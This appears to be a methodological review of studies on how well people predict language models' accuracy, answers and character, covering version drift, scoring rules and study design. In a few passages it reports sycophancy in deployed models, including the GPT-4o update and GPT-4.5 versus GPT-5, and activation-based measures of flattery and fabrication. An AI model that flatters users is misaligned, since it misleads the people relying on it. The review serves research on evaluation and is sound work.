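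Findings about individual questions may no longer hold even if the success rate is unchanged. Suppose an old and a new model each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their failures are unrelated. Both models will fail on only about ten questions, and their outcomes will differ on about 180. Readers could then learn very little about the new model from a list of questions on which people were "surprisingly wrong" about the old one.

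### Remedies and their limits

Requesting a dated version of the model keeps later training updates out of the study, but server faults can still affect the outputs. Dated versions also expire. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI kept its versions for only a few months, which made research with them hard to reproduce. A dated version may also differ from what people use, because apps like ChatGPT move their users to new versions and add their own instructions. A study about the app should collect outputs from the app in the same weeks as it collects the forecasts.

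Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Researchers who keep a copy can run the same model years later, provided they also keep the software, the prompts and the settings, including the number format. This is the best way to make a study repeatable, but participants may have little experience with the model, so the study may not show how well they can predict the products they use every day.

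Whatever model they use, researchers should save and publish every output. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, so critics could see that the March version listed divisors without testing them. Jones and colleagues had kept their conversations, so after GPT-4.5 was gone they could still compare how often it and GPT-5 flattered people. Researchers can't use an archive to ask the model new questions or get more draws, so they should collect several draws per item while the model is still available.

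Researchers should save each output with the time, the version name, the settings, and any system prompt and tools. Companies may disclose a fault weeks after it began. A researcher who had used Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could use the saved times to exclude answers from the affected days and check whether the results changed.

Reference prompts can reveal changes that the company hasn't announced. These are a fixed set of prompts that the researcher runs again and again through the same interface. Because outputs vary from run to run, one different answer proves nothing, but a permutation test can show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce:

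1. Run each reference prompt ten times before collecting forecasts, and grade the outputs.
2. Do the same after the last forecast.
3. For each prompt, square the difference between the two success rates. Add up the squares.
4. For each prompt, shuffle the 20 outcomes into two random groups of ten, and calculate the total again. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. Find the share of shuffles with a total at least as large as the real one. If it is below 5%, the model's behavior has probably changed.

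Squaring the differences matters because a model may improve on some prompts and get worse on others, leaving its average the same. Reference prompts work best when the model gets them right about half the time. If a change shifts the log-odds of success by a small amount d, the success rate p moves by about p(1 − p)d, while the standard error from n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n). Their ratio is d√(np(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. A prompt the model gets right 50% of the time gives as much information about this kind of shift as about 25 prompts it gets right 99% of the time.

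A small or intermittent fault is still hard to detect. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85.2%, as in the earlier example, with 80% probability can take about 735 draws before the fault and 735 during it if each draw uses a different prompt. Repeating the same prompts reduces the number, because differences between prompts cancel out. Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% threshold and daily tests for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% even if nothing changes, so the researcher should set a stricter threshold in advance.

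Reference prompts also have to test the behavior the study is about. OpenAI's test results for the GPT-4o update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Anthropic couldn't at first reproduce the Claude Code problems with its own tests. A set of 50 arithmetic prompts is unlikely to detect that a model has become more flattering. Even if reference prompts detect a change, they won't reveal its cause.

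Measuring how well people predict a new model requires new forecasts. A repeat study should recruit new participants in the same way, since the original ones may have learned from taking part. It should include some of the old items, for comparison, and some new ones from the same population. Published items may have entered the new model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a suspected case involving earlier puzzles in the series, in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. If the new model does much better on the old items than on the new ones, leaked answers are a possible reason. Keeping some items unpublished from the start makes this easier to check.

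### Which findings can outlive a model

Accuracy, Brier scores and overconfidence depend on the target model's outputs, so each result applies to one version and one period. A paper should say, for example, that people underestimated a named version by eight points in a particular month, rather than that people underestimate AI.

Findings about how people reason are more likely to last. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect ChatGPT to struggle with problems that are hard for humans. This result describes only people's forecasts, which a new model doesn't change by itself. But if the new model gets easy and hard problems right equally often, people who rely on human difficulty will make larger mistakes than before. They may also stop relying on it as they gain experience, so researchers should retest even these findings from time to time.

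Differences between conditions can also persist when the model changes, though their direction is more likely to persist than their size. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned after each conversation whether the advisor had been right. At the end, GPT-4.5 persuaded 95% of participants to change their answer if its advice had always been correct, and 80% if it had been correct half the time. With GPT-5, the figures were 90% and 55%. A good record made both advisors more persuasive, although they behaved quite differently. The gap grew from 15 points to 35, but the participants and the choice of questions had also changed, so the new model may not be the reason.

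When the model changes, a difference in scores is less likely to hold than a difference in forecasts. The same shift in forecasts can improve scores at one success rate and worsen them at another, as with the explanation that helped only on a balanced test. For example, a warning that lowers every forecast from 90% to 80% improves the Brier score from 0.154 to 0.148 for the model that succeeds 82% of the time, but worsens it from 0.026 to 0.052 for the successor that succeeds 98% of the time.

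## Published forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly

In 2023, people could estimate roughly how often ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems, but they could barely predict which ones it would get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT 3.5 had solved each of 11 problems from a set of 414, which produced 10,021 forecasts. The average forecast was 80%, and the model had solved 82% of the problems.

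### Average accuracy and accuracy on each problem

The two averages remain close after allowing for sampling error and the mix of problems, so they give no sign that people overestimated or underestimated this model. With 414 problems, the margin of error on the model's success rate is about four points. Participants also saw a higher proportion of hard problems than the pool contains, because three of each person's 11 came from high-school tests, which make up only 13% of the pool. They gave lower forecasts on hard problems, so a representative mix would probably have raised the average forecast by a point or two.

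Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people judge the average well applies to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023, when they ran it. They also ran GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the same problems, and the lines they fitted to the results imply that GPT-4 got about 95% right and Bard about 65%. The same forecasts would have been 15 points too low for GPT-4 and 15 points too high for Bard.

The forecasts barely predicted which problems the model would solve. In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux regress the model's results on the forecasts and get a slope of 0.06, so a forecast 50 percentage points higher went with a success rate only three points higher. When another 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen participant had solved each problem, the slope was 0.58.

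The appendix also reports that the forecasts explain 39.1% of the variation in people's results and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the outcome for people was the share of participants who solved the problem, averaged over about 40 attempts, while the outcome for ChatGPT was a single right or wrong answer. If human success rates on the problems have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, which fits the published range, scoring against single human attempts would have reduced the 39% to about 11%. The slopes don't have this problem, so it is fairer to compare those. They are 0.58 for people and 0.06 for ChatGPT, which is still a very large difference.

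The paper doesn't report a Brier score, but its other figures put a limit on one. Of all the forecasts about ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%. Since the average was 80%, the rest must have averaged 65%, which makes the variance of the forecasts at least

0.43 × 0.20² + 0.57 × 0.15² = 0.030.

The Brier score is the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes plus the squared error of the average, minus twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes. The slope of 0.06 means that the covariance is 0.06 times the variance of the forecasts. The score is therefore at least

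0.030 × (1 − 0.12) + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.02² = 0.174.

If everyone had forecast 80% every time, the score would have been 0.148. Relative to the base rate, the forecasts have a skill of −0.18 at best. People's forecasts varied a lot from problem to problem, and this variation made them less accurate.

With one run per problem, it's unclear how much better anyone could have done, but work on other models suggests that the failures weren't all random. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activity just before the models began to answer. The classifiers could predict success on mathematics and programming questions. Some failures are therefore predictable, though people may not be able to predict them from the question alone.

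### Human difficulty as a guide

The forecasts varied mainly because people expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of participants who got it wrong. For each extra percentage point of difficulty, the average forecast fell by 0.32 points, from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 0.1 points for each point of difficulty, which is not significantly different from zero.

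One answer to each of 414 problems isn't enough to show that the model's true slope is flat. The data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.3 points, slightly less than the fall in people's forecasts. They therefore only narrowly support the claim that people relied too much on how hard the problems are for humans. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that ChatGPT's performance is uncorrelated with difficulty.

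Human difficulty looks like a more sensible guide in the results for the other two models. Bard's success rate fell by 0.3 points per point of difficulty, almost exactly the drop people expected of ChatGPT, while GPT-4's fell by 0.1. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions easy for their human participants were also easier for several families of models. However, there was no range of easy questions that the larger and more heavily trained models answered reliably.

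Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people learn from a model's results. Participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their forecast for another. After a success, forecasts rose by 0.16 points more for each extra percentage point of people who fail the solved problem. Seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 87% of people fail therefore raised forecasts by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail. The effect of difficulty was about half as large after failures, and failures on easier problems lowered forecasts more.

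The main weakness of this finding is that the problems people learned from came from four sets of only ten. But other studies have found similar results. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy". In a field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 905 current or prospective parents read conversations with a parenting chatbot. Some saw errors that a reasonable person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw equally useless answers that were less related to the question, such as advice on baby food. After the first error, the second group's estimate of the chatbot's performance was about 14 points lower.

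Experience seems to correct the reliance on difficulty. In a further experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either an AI or a person and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The researchers picked the problems so that the AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard ones right. Among 59 people who saw the AI presented in a human-like way, the forecasts changed as follows:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
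|---|---|---|
| Forecast of AI success at the start | 89% | 79% |
| Forecast at the end | 71% | 70% |
| Actual AI success | 66% | 66% |

The ten-point gap shrank to one point after participants had seen the AI attempt only about 37 problems. Even so, 34% of this group chose the AI for both kinds of problem at the end, although a person would have been better at the easy ones. The paper attributes this to a lasting false belief about AI. The table suggests another cause. Participants also underestimated people, giving them a 72% chance on the easy problems when the true rate was 78%, so they saw almost no difference between people and the AI.

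### How much of the overestimation comes from the choice of questions

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people consistently overestimate how accurate language models are. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct.

The models did worse on the study's questions than on the full sets because the researchers spread the questions evenly across the models' confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini, for example, got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 that participants could see. The paper reports people's average confidence only in a graph, but two other measures limit the range it could fall in.

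The upper limit is the calibration error, which counts gaps in both directions, so the overall gap can't be larger. The lower limit comes from the paper's "overconfidence error", which counts only the bins where people were too confident and multiplies each gap by the confidence level. Since confidence is at most 1, the true total of these gaps is at least as large as this measure. Subtracting the underconfident bins then gives

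overall overestimate ≥ 2 × overconfidence error − calibration error.

For GPT-3.5, people's overestimate was therefore between 2 × 0.220 − 0.264 = 0.176 and 0.264. The same calculation for all three models, followed by a comparison with the full question sets, gives:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chosen questions | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| People's average confidence | 73–81% | 67–79% | 63–80% |
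| Overestimate on the chosen questions | 18–26 points | 17–29 points | 0–17 points |
| Accuracy on the full set | 63% | 51% | 85% |
| Error if confidence stayed the same | 10–18 points too high | 16–28 points too high | 5–22 points too low |

Selection explains almost none of the overestimate for PaLM 2 and about eight points of it for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o-mini, it explains the whole overestimate, and correcting for it leaves an underestimate. People would have been more confident on the full set, because more of the answers would have been right. The increase would probably have been a few points at most, since their confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

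The limits are approximate. Each participant's questions were also balanced across confidence levels, and only 52% of the GPT-3.5 answers and 47% of the PaLM 2 answers that people saw were correct. Using these figures lowers the confidence ranges for those two models by three points but does not change the conclusions.

How the researchers prompted the model also matters. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full set right when it saw only the question, and 71% when the prompt included five worked examples. With the examples, the same level of confidence would be only 2 to 10 points too high. People may also not have known that the model answered with a single letter before writing any explanation. A second prompt then told the model what its answer was and asked it to justify it.

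The study therefore supports the claim of overestimation only for two older models, prompted in this way, on exam questions. Its data contradict the claim for GPT-4o-mini on trivia.

### What Steyvers and colleagues' other comparisons show

The study gives better evidence about discrimination. People's AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, while the AUC of the models' own confidence was 0.75 to 0.78. The study selected questions evenly across levels of model confidence, which can raise or lower AUC. GPT-4o-mini's AUC was 0.85 on the 5,000 trivia questions but 0.78 on the selected ones, while PaLM 2's rose from 0.73 to 0.75. A similar shift in people's AUC would still leave it well below the models'.

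This weakness may be specific to people who don't know the subject. After rating the model's answer to an exam question, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When their answer differed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others. These results don't show how well a physicist would judge answers about physics.

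The most secure finding in the paper is that, in the second experiment, people were more confident after long explanations than after short ones. They were least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. Different people saw the same question and answer with nine kinds of explanation, which combined three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty, so the difficulty of a question affected all the conditions equally.

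Longer explanations didn't help people recognize errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis favored no difference by about four to one. Both figures are low partly because the researchers told the models how certain to sound, regardless of the models' actual confidence, so the wording often misled people.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, people's AUC rose from 0.59 with ordinary explanations to 0.69, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20. Matching the wording to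 the model's confidence probably helps, but less than it appears to with the best cut-offs.

### Whether people misjudge stronger models more

Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, people's expectations fit GPT-4 worse than they fit seven weaker models. This conclusion depends on the many steps used to turn people's responses into the final score.

In the survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. When the questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimate. To get more revisions, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used it to choose a growing share of the questions over seven stages. The full set of 18,972 examples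 therefore can't show how often people generalize from one answer to another, but the random pairs show that they seldom do.

BERT also predicted whether people would revise their estimates, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 test pairs. A simple rule based only on the earlier result and whether the two questions came from the same task reached 0.69. However, the researchers took two thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that BERT had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest from the 1% it had rated least likely. Extreme cases are easier to tell apart than ordinary ones, so the AUC would probably be lower on a random sample. Using BERT's ratings to choose the pairs may also have helped it beat the larger models tested, including GPT-4.

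To compare language models, the researchers ran eight of them on 500 random pairs of questions. They estimated people's beliefs about these models instead of collecting forecasts. BERT predicted how likely people were to revise their beliefs after seeing a model's earlier answer, and the researchers used averages from the survey to turn those predictions into estimated beliefs.

They then scored a belief b as b if the model was right and as α(1 − b) if it was wrong. They divided the total by the highest possible score, so that 1 is perfect. The weight α depends on how sure a user has to be before relying on the model. If the user requires 50%, α is 1, and if the user requires 99%, α is 99. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with weighted log loss, which they call cross-entropy. Four of the eight models had these results:

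| | Original score, 50% | Original score, 99% | Log loss, 50% | Log loss, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 | 0.788 | 0.938 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 | 0.701 | 0.969 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 | 0.668 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 | 0.588 | 0.977 |

A higher original score or a lower log loss is better. GPT-4 ranks first on both measures when the user requires 50% and last when the user requires 99%.

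The reported difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small. With α at 99, wrong answers dominate the original score, so it is close to 1 minus the average belief on the questions the model got wrong. That average was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores. If GPT-4 got 150 of the 500 questions wrong, and the estimated beliefs had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of GPT-4's average alone would be 15 / √150 = 1.2 points, about as large as the gap.

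The order of the models is fairly consistent, so chance may not fully explain it, but the method would produce this order even if people reasoned perfectly. Estimated beliefs are higher after a correct answer, and stronger models give more correct answers, so estimated beliefs about them are higher on every kind of question, including those they go on to fail. Looking only at the failures selects by outcome, which makes this reasonable confidence look like a mistake.

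The original score is also linear in the belief, so honest beliefs don't generally get the best result. Suppose people know exactly how often each of two models is right but can't tell which questions it will fail. With α at 99, a model that is right half the time scores 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time scores

(0.9 × 0.9 + 99 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 99 × 0.1) = 0.17.

The stronger model gets a much worse score even though people's beliefs about both are as good as they can be.

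Log loss gives the same order. It is normally a proper score, but multiplying the loss on wrong answers by 99 makes it improper, as does any weight that depends on the outcome. GPT-4 has the best score in the column for users who require 50%, which has no such weight.

Differences in the models' accuracy could explain most of the differences in people's scores. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly would have a log loss of 0.59 for a model that is right 78% of the time and 0.79 for one that is right 37% of the time. These losses almost exactly match the published ones for GPT-4 and Alpaca, so the lower loss for GPT-4 doesn't show that people understand it better.

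The study doesn't establish that people misjudge stronger models more when stakes are high. A direct test would need real forecasts about named models. It would count the wrong answers a cautious user would have accepted and the right answers the user would have rejected, then weight each by how serious the mistake would be.

Another appendix has a smaller test that uses people's real estimates. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions and knew that each came from either an AI or a person, but not which. Their estimates for a second question were more accurate when the answers came from a person. Human answers were right more often when respondents were more confident, but the pattern for language models was less clear. This fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found, and the test doesn't rely on estimated beliefs or the linear score. But it covers only two kinds of question and 585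 pairs, and the human answers came from 15 people.

### Scoring worse than a constant 50%

The results of Carlini's GPT-4 game look like the strongest evidence that people can't predict a model. The results page lists players' average log loss on each of 28 questions, and the mean is 1.40. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.69. Players did worse than that on every question except "Capital of Paris" (0.12) and "Integration by parts" (0.56).

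A few very confident mistakes can produce an average log loss of 1.40. The largest loss shown on the page is 6.908, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.1%. Players who were always 99.9% certain and were right four times out of five would have an average log loss of 1.38, about the same as in the game. Their Brier score would be 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If the game had limited forecasts to between 5% and 95%, their log loss would have been 0.64, also better than always saying 50%. The game's average is therefore compatible with players who know quite a lot about GPT-4 but are much too confident in their forecasts.

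For example, the page shows one player with an average log loss of 1.23, 60% of which came from three completely confident mistakes. If the player had said 50% on those three questions and changed nothing else, the average would have been 0.57.

The choice of questions could explain a similar amount. The page invites visitors to send in questions that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4", and existing questions include drawing the US flag, finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and writing "hello" in text characters. Suppose GPT-4 gets half of such questions right, and a player gives each one a 90% chance because that is how often the model answers everyday questions correctly. The player's log loss will be 1.20. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change the result much, since the standard error of the 1.40 across questions is only about 0.1, but using a random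 sample of ordinary requests might.

The players chose to take part, so they don't represent the public. Visitors to a researcher's website probably know more about AI than most people, which should have improved the scores. But the game ranks players against one another and has no stakes, which may encourage bold guesses. The page doesn't separate these effects.

The game's results support the advice it gives players to be less confident, but they don't show that people know less about GPT-4 than someone who has never heard of it. Carlini warns on the front page that the questions are about GPT-4 as it was at launch and that later models probably behave differently.

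### Evidence on newer models

It is hard to find studies in which people forecast whether a model from 2025 or 2026 will answer correctly, but several recent papers cover parts of this topic.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines how people revise their beliefs after seeing whether an AI's answer was right. It has the same tasks and the same numbers of people and trials as the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which used a scripted assistant and so could not test beliefs about a real model.

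*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. It breaks down the accuracy of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others by how difficult people rated each question and how feasible they thought it was to predict the result. These ratings describe the questions, not a particular model, so they aren't forecasts of whether a model will succeed. Researchers could still use them as a baseline, by checking whether people's forecasts for a specific model are more accurate than predictions based on the ratings alone.

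*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a model's forecasts of its own success. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of resolving 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It greatly overestimated how many it would resolve, but it gave meaningfully higher chances to the ones it did resolve. The authors conclude that mathematicians can use the model's confidence to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict which ones it will solve. By contrast, people's forecasts of ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics were accurate on average, but their ranking was close to chance.

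## Published predictions of what a model will say or choose

Most studies of how well people predict a model's answers come from research on whether explanations help people make those predictions. The researchers measured accuracy without an explanation mainly for comparison. They chose items to test explanations, and those items seldom represent what people ordinarily ask a model.

### From classifiers to language models

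In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict the outputs of two small classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In a second test, they saw one input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version. The classifier was right on half the cases, so students could not predict its output just by knowing the correct category.

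Without explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on incomes. The five kinds of explanation changed these figures by −2 to +11 points, with margins of error of 9 to 13 points. Two of the paper's 20 comparisons were statistically significant. LIME, a method that lists the features behind an output, added 11 points on the income data, and a method that compares each case with typical examples added 10 points on edited inputs. If no explanation had any effect, 20 independent comparisons would still produce two or more significant results about 26% of the time, so the evidence for either method is weak. Practice could also explain part of any gain, because no group predicted twice without explanations.

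Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the second test to language models. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared versions of ChatGPT.) In their example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read such explanations and inferred the model's answers to follow-up questions. Their inferences matched 77% of GPT-3.5's answers and 81% to 84% of GPT-4's.

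These figures count only the follow-ups that the explanation seemed to settle, about 59% of the total. If people had guessed the rest at random, their average accuracy would have dropped from 80% to about 67%. The study had no condition without explanations. The two models got 76% of the original questions right, so a person who ignored the explanations and knew the correct answers might have scored almost as well if the follow-ups were about as hard.

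When the researchers made the model argue for an answer it had rejected, the share of correct inferences fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that people used the explanations, but not that a genuine explanation is better than none. People were also poor judges of which explanations would help them. How plausible they found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well it predicted the model's other answers, and Hase and Bansal likewise found that students' ratings didn't predict which explanations were useful.

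### Predicting GPT-4's yes-or-no answers

Hong and Roth showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a question and had them predict its answer to a follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and then with it. The volunteers were all students, and most used language models frequently. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 said no. The follow-up was whether they could if they were modified to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

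The last column below shows how often a forecaster would have been right by always predicting that the model would repeat its answer. It comes from the paper's figures on how often each kind of follow-up changes a model's answer.

| Follow-up question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Repeating the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 60% |
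| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% | 65% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Reverses a condition with "if" | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| All, as reported | 61.4% | 63.4% | 54% |

The overall 61.4% combines two very different results. On the first three kinds of question, people were right 78% of the time without an explanation. On the other four, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. People correctly guessed 53% of the answers to follow-ups written by language models, which is especially surprising because the models had been told to write questions whose answers one could confidently guess from the first answer.

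The study's best-supported result is that accuracy depends on the type of question. The highest and lowest accuracies differ by 46 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 9 points even with only 50 predictions for each type.

It is less clear whether the volunteers knew anything about GPT-4 beyond its tendency to repeat itself. They beat the repetition baseline by about seven points overall, but the paper doesn't specify which model the baseline figures describe, and those figures aren't limited to the 50 questions in the human study. If GPT-4 repeated its answer on 82% of the "all" to "some" questions that people saw, a rule of predicting repetition would have done as well as they did. The paper's examples suggest that many participants followed that rule when a follow-up was close to the original. The paper also doesn't report repeated runs, so some of the remaining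 errors may come from variation in GPT-4's answers.

The paper also concludes that explanations improve people's predictions. The gain is 2.0 points. The paper gives 100 predictions for each kind of question, or 700 per condition. If they were all independent, the standard error of the gain would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) = 0.026,

so the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +7 points.

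Pairing could make the estimate more precise. The same people predicted the same answers twice, so only the guesses they changed affect the result. If a share d of guesses changed, the standard error is approximately √(d / 700), or 1.7 points when a fifth of them change. The gain would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 7% changed, and the paper doesn't report this share.

Clustering, by contrast, increases the standard error, because follow-ups to the same question share an explanation and an unusually helpful one improves several predictions at once. With 14 predictions per original question and a correlation of 0.05 between their changes, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 13 × 0.05) = 1.28, from 1.7 points to 2.2. Differences among the 28 people in how much the explanations help them would increase it further.

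There may also have been fewer than 700 separate predictions per condition. Of the 14 accuracy percentages for the seven kinds of question, 13 are even numbers. That would be unlikely if each percentage came from 100 predictions, but percentages from 50 predictions are always even. With 350 predictions per condition, the standard error would be 3.7 points if the predictions were independent.

Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 while accuracy barely changed, which resembles the effect of long explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Even if individual changes in confidence had a standard deviation of a full point, the standard error with 28 people would be only 0.19, so the rise is real. The explanations may not have caused all of it, because everyone did the task without explanations first, and people may feel surer when they see a question for the second time.

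The instructions may have reduced the benefit of the explanations. According to the instructions, the explanation gave the robot's reasoning about the follow-up question, but in the example it explains the answer to the original question and ends with "So the answer is no." Anyone who believed the instructions would have copied that answer. A repeat of the study should correct the instructions and have a second group predict twice without explanations.

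With explanations, the stronger of two language models used in place of people gained about two points in accuracy on the questions it answered, much the same as people did. Across all questions, it gained 16 points on average with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. That figure is larger because the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, and explanations mostly made them decline less often.

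### Predicting a chatbot's character

For *Neural Transparency*, a team at the MIT Media Lab asked 80 people for a broader kind of prediction. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its character on eight 0-to-10 scales, one of which ran from sycophantic to honest. The team split each scale into its two ends, giving 16 traits, and had enough data to analyze 15 of them.

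The predictions correlated with the measurements on all 15 traits. The correlation was 0.68 for empathy and must have been at least about 0.36 for the others, because that is the smallest value that reaches the reported significance level with 80 people. However, participants expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the researchers measured.

The researchers measured these traits from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which it turns each token it reads, rather than by grading what the chatbots wrote. For sycophancy, they had the model answer questions under instructions to be sycophantic and then under instructions to be honest, and averaged the activations in each case. The difference between the two averages defines a direction. A chatbot's sycophancy score is how far its activations lie in that direction at the last token of its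 instructions, before it has written anything.

To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write instructions for five levels of each trait. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for a tendency to make things up. This shows that the scores change with the instructions, but not that readers would find a chatbot's replies sycophantic if it had a high sycophancy score.

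To compare people's ratings with the scores, the team also had to put them on the same scale. It divided positive scores by the highest score that deliberately extreme instructions produced, and negative scores by the lowest. A rating of 10 is therefore correct only if the chatbot is as extreme as those instructions could make it, which is probably not what participants meant by 10. Shorter instructions also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The paper cautions that converting coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

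The zero point is a bigger problem for the finding about sycophancy, because nothing in the procedure makes a score of zero correspond to a neutral chatbot. Suppose the raw scores run from −4 for the most honest instructions to +8 for the most sycophantic. A chatbot with a score of +1 is closer to the honest end, but the method treats every positive score as sycophantic and gives it 1/8, or 0.125. Someone who predicted mild honesty would appear to have underestimated sycophancy.

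The study's count of 11 misjudged traits out of 15 also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because each person gave only eight ratings, and the same rating produced both the overestimate of honesty and the underestimate of sycophancy. Shifting or stretching a scale affects correlations much less than it affects over- and underestimates, so the study is reasonable evidence that people can tell which instructions will raise or lower these scores. It doesn't establish that people underestimate sycophancy in what a chatbot says.

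The same team ran a larger study with 246 people, six traits and a different model (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*). Participants read a chatbot's instructions, rated its character, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. In the first session, nobody saw the scores. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between ratings and scores, on a scale from −1 to 1:

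| | Ordinary assistant | Role-playing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, against the score from the instructions | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat, against the same score | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, against the average score during it | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that people are poorly calibrated and that talking to the chatbot doesn't help. The errors look large, but the paper gives no simple baseline to compare them with. If the true scores were typically 0.5 away from zero, leaving every slider in the middle would give an error of 0.5, and moving the sliders at random would give an error of about 0.76. Participants would then have done better than random but worse than someone who left the sliders alone. Different true scores would lead to a different conclusion, so researchers should report the error of a constant rating of zero.

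The participants' ratings and the study's scores may describe different things. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's average empathy score was −0.38, so the study recorded an error of 1.38, even though the replies read as supportive, according to the paper. A panel of readers grading the conversation might well have agreed with the participant.

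The researchers calculate each score from the last token of the user's message, so it can change with the topic before the chatbot has replied. In another conversation, a question about retirement savings moved the empathy score from slightly positive to −0.65. That participant found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", so the scores sometimes match people's impressions. But if the scores often differ from those impressions, people who learn from the replies will make predictions further from the scores used as the answer key, and their measured error will rise even as they understand the chatbot's behavior better.

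The scales have the same weaknesses as in the first study. The researchers again did not adjust the zero point, and set the ends at the most extreme scores from simulated conversations. The scores followed the intended strength of written instructions more closely this time, with at least 90% of the variation explained for every trait. Three people also rated a sample of those instructions and came within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. Neither check had people grade the replies from the study's own conversations.

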